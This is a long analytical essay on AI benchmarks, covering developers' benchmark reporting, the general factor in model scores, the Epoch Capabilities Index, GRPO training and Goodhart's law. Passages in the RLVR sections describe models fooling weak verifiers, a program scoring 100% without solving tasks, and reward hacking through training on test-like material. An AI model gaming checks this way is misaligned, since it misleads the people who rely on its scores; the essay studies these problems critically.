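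Publishing a measure also makes it harder to keep pure. Outsiders have little reason to trust a score unless they know something about the tasks and can check the result, but those details also help developers train for the test. Once investors watch a number, managers have a reason to reward staff for raising it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) describes Goodhart's law as a caution against applying competitive pressure to statistical measurement, and publication creates that pressure. A developer that found a pure measure would therefore have good reason to keep it secret, and would then need other numbers for its advertising.

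Developers publish many other numbers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. It found 231 across the 112 releases that mentioned any. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

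Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that cited it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they then reported their own models' results. They also kept citing HLE after its errors were known, with more than 60% of its mentions coming after FutureHouse published its criticism of the exam's chemistry and biology answers.

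Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are now marketing tools as much as scientific ones. This seems right for release announcements. But they left out the more technical model cards and could not examine internal tests, so we can't conclude that developers are equally careless in private. Some of the variety in the tests cited is also reasonable, since the study covers models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests from chatbots. Buyers did have some basis for comparison, as 74.5% of the announcements cited at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

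Developers also change which tests they report over time. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, an older mathematics test. Both tests were close to saturation, which is a good reason to drop them. But a developer might also omit a test to save money or avoid an unflattering comparison, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

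### If AI systems did the research

A trustworthy measure would matter even more if AI systems took over AI research. Some people expect such systems to build better successors, which would build better ones still. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the usual doubts, which are that new ideas may become harder to find or that progress may depend on scarce computing power. Reed has a different doubt, because he thinks automated researchers shut away in a data centre could not tell whether they were making general progress.

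Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise and do not accumulate a single general ability. For most jobs, he says, companies have nothing for models to practise on. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a business, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing these things. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently would not help if the relevant data does not exist, and simulation would not help if the simulator cannot predict how real customers or voters would react. The automated researchers would therefore improve their models against benchmarks, and the models would seem to approach superintelligence without becoming much more capable outside the laboratory. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity". He concludes that general progress requires putting models to work throughout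 the economy.

The evidence for his starting point is mixed. Opus 5's weakness at cyberattacks fits the idea that models need practice, if the weakness comes partly from avoiding the training. Sonnet 5 is evidence against it, since Anthropic thinks that model's cyber skills came from general ability. Neither case is decisive, because attacking software is closely related to programming, which developers train models to do intensively. Reed also makes an exception for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can be its own customer. This exception is large because much of AI research is coding.

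Reed goes too far when he suggests that isolated researchers would have almost nothing to guide them. They could keep many kinds of task out of training, like the 95 in the example, and check whether performance on those improved. They could also ask a model to predict the outcomes of old drug trials whose results it had never seen. Reed himself notes that the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in code. That finding came from comparing the graders' verdicts with the maintainers', and a developer can pay for such comparisons without first deploying its model across the economy.

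Reed's case is stronger for work whose success depends on how other people respond, such as running a company or winning an election, because nobody can hold out a realistic test of it. But the isolated data centre may never exist. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises Epoch AI's view that AI will be doing many other remote jobs by the time it can automate much of research. If so, developers would have the feedback Reed thinks they need. The post questions this view, suggesting that research may be among the earlier jobs automated.

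Much also depends on why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If the cause is a single underlying ability, automated researchers who improved it on tasks they could measure would improve it on the rest as well, and a modest set of held-out tests would confirm the improvement. If scores rise together only because developers train on many things at once, progress on the measured tasks might not improve the others, and Reed would be largely right.

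## One number drawn from many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to test different things. This is the best reason to think a single number could describe a model's ability. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago and still disagree about its cause.

### The general factor in human test scores

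In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and proposed that a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, accounts for this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the later evidence, much of which supports Spearman. Researchers have found these positive correlations in many populations and with many sets of tests. When they calculate *g* from two different sets, the results correlate at more than 0.95, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. *g* also predicts people's job performance, education and health.

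Researchers can extract such a factor with principal component analysis. They first put every test on the same scale, so that the average score is 0 and a typical deviation from it is 1. They then find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is called the first principal component. It captures almost all the differences between people if the test scores all rise and fall together, but varies hardly more than a single test if the tests have nothing in common.

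When *K* tests all correlate with each other at the same positive level *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

Twelve tests that correlate at 0.5 with one another give a share of 6.5 ÷ 12, or 54%. Four such tests give 62.5%, and a very large number give just over 50%. So a high share partly reflects a short list of tests, and percentages from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of tests. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer.

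### Why a factor need not be an ability

Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a cause inside the head. Spearman thought of the cause as mental energy, and others have identified it with the brain's speed or a particular brain network. But the regularity can exist without any such cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916.

Suppose a mind contains 1,000 equally important small skills that vary independently, and every test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 250 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With twelve such tests, the first component explains about 54% of the variance in scores, well within the range that psychologists find in people, even though this mind has no general ability. In another theory, abilities help each other grow. For example, reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, which makes reading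 easier.

Language models can show a general factor without a general ability for other reasons too. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate across a few years of releases. Most models have learned from much the same internet text. Developers also know which benchmarks matter and work on many of them at once, which has no real counterpart in psychology.

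The cause of the factor matters little for prediction. An insurer choosing a model only needs the factor to correlate with good work. The cause matters much more to a developer that wants gains on tested tasks to carry over to untested ones.

### Studies of AI models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in models shared on the website Hugging Face. The published version of the study uses scores downloaded in March 2024. The researchers started with 3,862 models, removed those that looked like slight variations of others, and kept 591 with scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 50% they cite for people.

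The sample was large, but the tests were not very diverse. Nine of the twelve drew their questions from MMLU, and none involved pictures or spatial reasoning. The models were also mostly small by today's standards, and larger ones tended to score higher on the general factor (the correlation was 0.54). Ilić and Gignac thought the narrow range of tests might have inflated the factor. They left open whether it represents intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise acquired from training data.

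More recently, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) similarly found, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. They see this as a defect in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Epoch AI compared benchmarks two at a time, using only the order in which each ranked the models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, although its notes on the analysis give the number of benchmarks as 15. Benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, correlated at 0.79, and those in different categories at 0.68. A coding test therefore predicts the ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does. But some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and some covered models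 released years apart. A wide range of release dates can raise the correlation, because almost any benchmark will rank GPT-2 XL, from 2019, below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025.

The general factor looks weaker in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Greg Burnham wrote for Epoch AI after the release of Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025. The first principal component captured about half the variance, which, with many tests, corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5. The benchmarks' weights on that component were all positive and fairly even, so no single kind of test dominated. Burnham's benchmarks were more diverse than Ilić and Gignac's, and included operating a desktop computer, understanding videos and designing mechanical parts. He had to fill in missing scores by borrowing from similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

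Krakauer asked whether the factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. He then divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately on four tests: MMLU, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the coding test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
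|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all began by training ever larger models on more text, and then started to specialise. He acknowledges that the last period includes only four models, too few for a significance test. The earlier decline has slightly better support. When he added GPQA Diamond as a fifth test, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each.

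Saturation may account for some of this. If every new model scores between 93% and 96% on school arithmetic, the remaining differences are largely chance and will hardly correlate with scores on other tests. A weaker factor on old tests could then mean that the tests no longer distinguish between models, even if the models are no more specialised than before.

In his data, later models being better at everything explains only part of the general factor. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance across all 19 models with scores on the five tests, and it still accounted for 77% after he subtracted the average improvement from one release date to the next. This subtraction does not remove the effect of model size, since a large and a small model released on the same day will still differ on almost every test.

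### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An average of benchmark scores is a poor way to compare models over several years. Old and new models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones will have a high average. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likens to item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare pupils who had taken different exams.

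The index gives each model one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As capability rises further, the expected score approaches 100% but never reaches it.

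A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better for distinguishing models of nearly equal capability, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

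*C*, *D* and *α* are unknown beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them all together from the scores. This is possible because different tests have some models in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on a test and model B scores 73%. If the test's slope is 1, B must be one unit more capable than A. Models B and C then take a harder test, also with a slope of 1, and score 50% and 73%. C is therefore one unit above B, so it is two units above A, even though A and C never took the same test.

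Real scores never fit this neatly. The current version of the index uses Bayesian statistics to find the range of values that are plausible given the scores. Epoch AI reports the mean of that range for each model, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical assumptions hold. The calculation allows for more noise in some benchmarks than in others, and for less noise in scores near 0% or 100% than in scores near the middle.

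Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

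Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and states that 264 models have published values. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, most of which are older tests such as MMLU. It adjusts scores for known mistakes in the answer keys and for guessing, so that 40% on a test with four options per question counts as (40 − 25) ÷ 75, or 20%. If a model has been tested at several settings, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark. A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to get a value, because scores outside that range give little information about how capable it is.

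According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. Globaia, which publishes charts based on Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-4, from March 2023, at 122 and the record as 174 in November 2026, held by Claude Fable 5.2. For a model at 174, the formula predicts a score of 99.8% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, and 91% on one like WeirdML. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder ones.

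### What training on one test does to the index

Suppose an index has only two tests, both with slope 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 2. A model with capability 1 should score σ(1) = 73% on the easier test and σ(−1) = 27% on the harder one. Its developer then trains it on only the harder test until it scores 73% there too. It has learned nothing else, so it still scores 73% on the easier test.

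The index needs a single value of *C* that fits both scores. One simple method, least squares, picks the value with the smallest sum of squared errors. The table shows how well several values fit when the difficulties and slopes stay fixed.

| Capability C | Predicted score, easier test | Predicted score, harder test | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.214 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 0.076 |
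| 2.7 | 94% | 67% | 0.046 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.049 |

The best fit is about 2.7, closer to the 3 that the harder test implies than to the 1 that the easier test implies. The easier test is close to saturation at this level, so its predicted score changes little between *C* = 2 and *C* = 3 and has little effect on the estimate. Epoch AI's own method would give a somewhat lower value, perhaps 2.5, because it assumes less random variation near 100% and so gives more weight to the disappointing score on the easier test. If both tests had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a rise of 1.7 units would correspond to about 8 points on the ECI scale, or seven months of progress at the recent rate.

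Adding tests dilutes the effect of training on one of them. Suppose there are ten tests, five with a difficulty of 0 and five with a difficulty of 2, and the developer trains on one of the harder ones. The least-squares estimate rises only from 1 to about 1.3. With 59 benchmarks, training on one should usually move the index very little, although the effect can be much larger for a model with only four scores.

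But dilution depends on the developer not training on the other tests. If the developer trains on all five of the harder tests, the estimate goes back up to 2.7, the same as with two tests. If it trains on all ten and the model scores 95% on the easier five and 73% on the harder five, the estimate is exactly 3 and the fit is perfect. The model then gets the same index as one that is really two units more capable. When the developer trains on only some of the tests, the mismatch between predicted and actual scores is at least a clue. In the two-test example, the model falls 21 points short of its predicted score on the easier test.

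The example also assumes that other models' scores have already determined the benchmarks' estimated difficulties. If every developer had trained on the harder test to the same extent, the joint calculation would mostly lower the test's estimated difficulty and would change the models' estimated capabilities much less. The index is therefore most vulnerable when some developers train for benchmarks more than others, or when new models are trained for them more than old ones.

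Epoch AI acknowledges this weakness and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of private models do. If so, open-weight models are further behind the leading private ones than the index suggests.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Burnham offers two explanations for why a single dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work, and the scores still rise together.

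AI has resembled each of these worlds at times. AlphaGo, which surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks that nobody had trained them for. Benchmark scores alone can hardly distinguish the two worlds, because we would expect a large first component in both.

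Burnham therefore looked at the second component, the weighted sum that varies most across models among those uncorrelated with the first. Models score high on it if they are good at operating software over many steps, as in simulated office work or the factory-building game Factorio, but relatively bad at understanding videos and solving the hardest mathematics problems in FrontierMath. A colleague immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude", and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5.

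Anthropic has concentrated on models that can program and use software independently. It put less effort into advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at it. Burnham sees this as a sign that ability at one kind of task transfers only partly to others, which favours the contingent explanation. He calls the evidence weak, and the component was only borderline statistically significant. It also reflects the models of 2024 and 2025, so more recent Claude models may not have this profile.

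Krakauer's data contain similar groupings. After he removed the general factor from the scores of 19 models, MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, while tests from different pairs tended to correlate negatively. He concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. That inference is risky because subtracting a general factor produces negative correlations by itself. With five tests that contribute about equally to the factor, the remaining scores must correlate at about −0.25 on average, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive pairs are more informative, although they come from only 19 models.

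Burnham thinks developers' spending is probably better evidence of how far skills transfer than his second component is. Companies pay heavily for practice material specific to particular industries, which makes most sense if skills learned in one industry don't transfer well to others. But they might also buy it because training on it improves performance generally.

He proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure no model had trained on it, and check whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. In the deep world, models that rank high on the index should do well on this benchmark, while in a purely contingent world they should do no better than other models.

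It is hard to know which tasks are unusual for a model, because developers do not publish their training data. A task that seems strange to researchers may be routine for the model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a researcher who collected well-known unusual benchmarks would find weaker correlations than really exist.

Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar for a different purpose. They gave ten models three tests adapted from clinical psychology: completing a grid of patterns, finding hidden tokens without searching the same box twice, and sorting cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with performance on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with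 standard benchmarks and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 across six models, so it seems to measure a separate visual skill.

Neither result settles much, because ten models are a small sample and these famous tests are surely discussed in the training data. The truth is probably between Burnham's two worlds, with a few broad abilities that each cover many tasks. Correlations among finished models can't show how far gains from training spread, so finding out would take experiments.

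In the deep world, the index estimates something real, and a mixed set of tests that nobody has trained on would keep it accurate. In the contingent world, it measures how much work developers have put into the things that benchmarks cover. That could still be useful, since benchmarks cover much of what customers want. Burnham expects models to keep improving broadly even in this case, as long as investors pay for the data and computing power. But each improvement would need its own funding, and the index would be a poor guide to how well models do work that nobody had funded.

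### Whether the scale has units

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Critics object that this equality comes entirely from the formula and not from the data.

It is easy to construct another scale that fits just as well. Replace each capability *C* with c = e^C and each difficulty *D* with d = e^D. The formula becomes

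score = c^α ÷ (c^α + d^α)

and it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20 on the new one. Steady progress has turned into accelerating progress, and no benchmark result can tell us which description is correct.

An advantage of Epoch AI's choice is that a gain of 10 points on its scale multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount, wherever the model started. On ARC-AGI, the odds rise about eightfold. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete half the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That gives the points some meaning outside the formula, although METR's measure is one of the index's 59 inputs.

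Designers usually aim benchmarks at the weaknesses of current models, because a test that every model passes is useless. Suppose they introduce a new test with a slope of 1 whenever models have climbed from 10% to 90% on the last one. Each climb adds 4.4 units of capability to the index, whether it took a fundamental advance or a month of training on one type of puzzle. The gap on the index between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 therefore depends partly on which tests people built in between. Keeping only questions that current models fail, as HLE's organisers did, also exaggerates later progress.

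A defender of the index can reply that rankings stay the same under any change of scale that preserves order. If model A scores higher than model B on *C*, it also scores higher on e^C. A developer choosing between two training recipes mainly needs to know which is better, and does not need equal units for that.

This reply answers the objection about units, but only partly answers the one about design. When models have different strengths, their rankings depend on which benchmarks go into the index. In Burnham's data, more tests of operating software would have helped Claude models, and more advanced mathematics would have helped OpenAI's. The choice of tests matters because one dimension accounts for only about half of the variance in his data, and close rankings therefore deserve some suspicion.

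Claims about acceleration compare the sizes of gains, so they need more than rankings. Globaia summarises an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026, which used the company's own version of the index. Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. If the index spaced its scores differently, the same test results would give a different ratio. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR thought this figure might be closer to the truth if Anthropic had been behind its competitors in 2025, but might be too low if the competitors' earlier models had been more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

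## Why a test that can be checked can also be trained on

A benchmark of verifiable tasks supplies both the tasks and the verifier that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs, so developers can easily tune a model to it. Whether the benchmark remains a useful measure after this tuning depends on what else the model learns and on what developers stand to gain from a higher score.

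### How RLVR turns scores into training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) took off when OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 nearly every other major developer had followed, according to Willison (2025). Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In GRPO, the model attempts the same question several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another.

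Suppose a model attempts the question about the divisors of 360 eight times and reaches the right answer, 24, in two of them. The verifier gives those two attempts a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0, so the mean is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean, is √(2 × 6) ÷ 8 = 0.433. The program subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage:

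right attempt: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73

wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

The program then calculates the small changes to the model's parameters that would make each fragment of text in each attempt more likely. It applies those changes in proportion to the advantage, which makes the text of the two right attempts more likely and the text of the six wrong ones less likely. A limit keeps any single round from changing these probabilities too much. If the limit is 20%, a fragment in a right attempt that had a probability of 0.50 stops contributing to the changes once its probability passes 0.60. The model then makes new attempts with its updated parameters.

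Earlier methods needed a second model, usually of similar size, to predict how well an attempt would turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory. But an attempt's advantage is now measured only against the other attempts at the same question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that developers therefore often run GRPO with far more attempts per question than older methods used.

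The advantages change with the number of right attempts in the group:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no update | none |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when scores are either right or wrong, the standard deviation is also the strength of the update. In the example, the two right attempts have a combined weight of 2 × 1.73 ÷ 8 = 0.43, and the six wrong ones have the same combined weight in the opposite direction. The model therefore learns the most from groups that split evenly and nothing from groups in which every attempt gets the same score. Such groups are common. A model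 that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups of eight would be entirely right or entirely wrong. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards these groups. Another, Dr. GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation.

GRPO scores only the model's final answer. One of the two right attempts might factorise 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiply 4 × 3 × 2 to get 24, while the other guesses, but both receive +1.73. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step separately, which can distinguish a good method from a lucky guess but requires a judge for the steps as well as the answer.

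A model's score can also rise a lot without the model solving anything it couldn't have solved before. If a model is right a quarter of the time, the chance of at least one right answer in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. Training that raised its success rate on single attempts to 90% would make it much more reliable, which customers would value, but it might not have learned any new method. Researchers disagree about how much of RLVR's effect is greater reliability of this kind. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared when the original and the trained model got the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same version of the test. The paper also cites work in which long training produced solutions that repeated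 sampling from the original model did not, and it concludes that RLVR does work.

### What a benchmark already contains

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on solving mathematics problems with tools, lists the inputs to GRPO as questions, correct answers and a rule-based verifier. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an attempt scores 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Testers mark HLE and many other benchmarks the same way.

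Karpathy has said that a model can practise a task only if it can start again from scratch, it can make many attempts efficiently, and a program can reward each attempt. Benchmark makers want the same conditions because they need to give every model the same starting point, test many models and mark the results with little labour.

The best questions for testing are often also the best for training. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't distinguish between models. GRPO gets the most training signal from questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A benchmark that is too hard for today's models is therefore somewhat protected from direct training, because there are no successes to reinforce, but it loses this protection at about the time its scores become informative.

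Benchmarks have too few questions for prolonged training. *DeepSeekMath* used around 144,000 questions for reinforcement learning, with 64 attempts at each, while even HLE has only 2,500 public questions. A model that practises on so few will soon get most of them right every time, and GRPO can't learn from a question when every attempt at it gets the same score. A developer who wants to continue training therefore needs more questions of the same sort.

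### Routes to a higher score

If the divisor question and its answer are in the training data, the model may just learn to write 24. Such contamination can be accidental, but people also leak answers on purpose. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

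A developer can also train on close imitations of benchmark questions, such as questions about the divisors of 420 or 504. A language model can write thousands of these, and a filter that removes exact copies will not catch them. Someone has to choose to produce them, but that person may only want a model that is better at arithmetic, and may copy the benchmark's format because it is well known in the field.

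Developers can imitate a benchmark even more loosely by building training environments around its subject. SWE-RL, a method from 2025, trained a model to repair software by comparing its repairs with those programmers had made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that the model solved 41.0% of the tasks in the human-verified version of SWE-bench, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time. It is unclear whether this counts as training for the test, because repairing software is useful work and practice should make a model better at it. Developers build such environments deliberately, but they may not be trying to raise a particular score.

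A model can fool a verifier without intending to. A poorly written verifier that searched for "24" anywhere in a reply would accept a list of every number from 1 to 100. If the model happened to produce such a list during training, GRPO would reinforce it like any other success. Researchers have also looked for such weaknesses deliberately. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that one team's program scored 100% on six benchmarks without solving a task.

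A developer can also get a higher score without further training by making several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Even if the developer is honestly trying to find the best version, some of the chosen version's lead over the others will be due to luck.

The usual scoring rule also encourages guessing. "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, so a guess can only help. In the example above, an attempt that admitted ignorance would receive the same −0.58 as a wrong answer. Tu and colleagues compared two DeepSeek models on factual questions. The model without reasoning training left 480 questions unanswered, while the model with it left 81. The reasoning model was also more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%), so it had improved in other ways too. But it did only modestly well on the questions it alone attempted, and a customer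 may prefer an honest refusal to most of those answers.

Of these routes, only a deliberate leak and imitation aimed at a particular benchmark require an intent to inflate a score. An honest developer can therefore still report a score that is too high.

### How developers choose what to train on

In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, Karpathy argued that benchmarks are "almost by construction verifiable environments", so developers can immediately apply RLVR to them, or use weaker methods based on synthetic practice data. He described how teams build training environments close to benchmarks in embedding space, a numerical map that places similar texts near each other. The model then becomes much better at a narrow range of tasks that includes the benchmark. He called training on the test set "a new art form" and asked what it would look like to excel on every benchmark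 and still not have AGI.

The word "almost" allows for tests that depend on human opinion, such as LMArena. But these offer limited protection, because a developer can train a second model to predict people's votes and use its predictions as scores. GRPO works with any numerical score. *DeepSeekMath* scored attempts with a similar trained model, and rule-based verifiers became standard for GRPO only later. Karpathy's argument is weaker when he claims that teams do this "inevitably", because he gives no figures to support that prediction about how people behave.

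Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested a mechanism a month earlier, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that developers don't need to choose their data for pretraining, because they use all of it. They do have to choose what to train on in reinforcement learning, and he hears that every company has teams producing new environments for it. He thinks these teams inadvertently train for the evaluations, because they want the model to look good on release and ask what training would help. If models also generalise poorly, he said, this could explain why they do so well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second one and then bring back the first. Patel replied that the human researchers are the ones doing the real reward hacking.

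Sutskever offered this as one of two possible explanations, and based it partly on hearsay. The other was that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded. He was also speaking about the models of late 2025. But his account is easier to believe than one in which companies knowingly cheat, because it requires only an ordinary motive.

He also compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so. The second student was probably more talented to begin with, so the comparison does not show that practice harms anyone. That student would also count as more intelligent under Chollet's definition, having reached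 a similar level with a hundredth of the experience. But the first student's extra practice makes the contest results less informative, because two very different students now have similar scores.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern gave the more familiar version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) cites both and illustrates Goodhart's law with a campaign against rats in colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid for each rat's tail, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

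Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen. Each has a counterpart in benchmarking.

The *regressional* variant of Goodhart's law arises because a score is ability plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky noise. Suppose the real abilities of models on a leaderboard typically differ from the average by 2 points, and chance typically moves a score by 2 points. If both follow a bell curve, a model that scores 6 points above average is probably only about 3 points better than average. This happens even if nobody trains for the test. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for it.

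In the extremal case, the relationship between score and ability holds in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfectly accurate model scores 95%. Up to that point, a higher score generally means a better model, but a model that scores 99% must have reproduced some of the key's mistakes.

In the *causal* case, someone changes the score, or one of its causes, in a way that breaks its link with ability. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on both may rise, but each will then probably be a weaker predictor of the other. A developer does something similar by teaching a model to eliminate implausible options in multiple-choice questions. Training on leaked answers is more like changing the pupils' marks, because it changes only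 the score.

In the *adversarial* variant, one party uses the score to make a decision, and another party with different aims responds by trying to raise it. For example, a hospital picks a model by its score on a medical exam, and developers who want the contract train for that exam. These developers deceive the customer, whereas in the causal variant a research team that trains on its own internal test mostly deceives itself.

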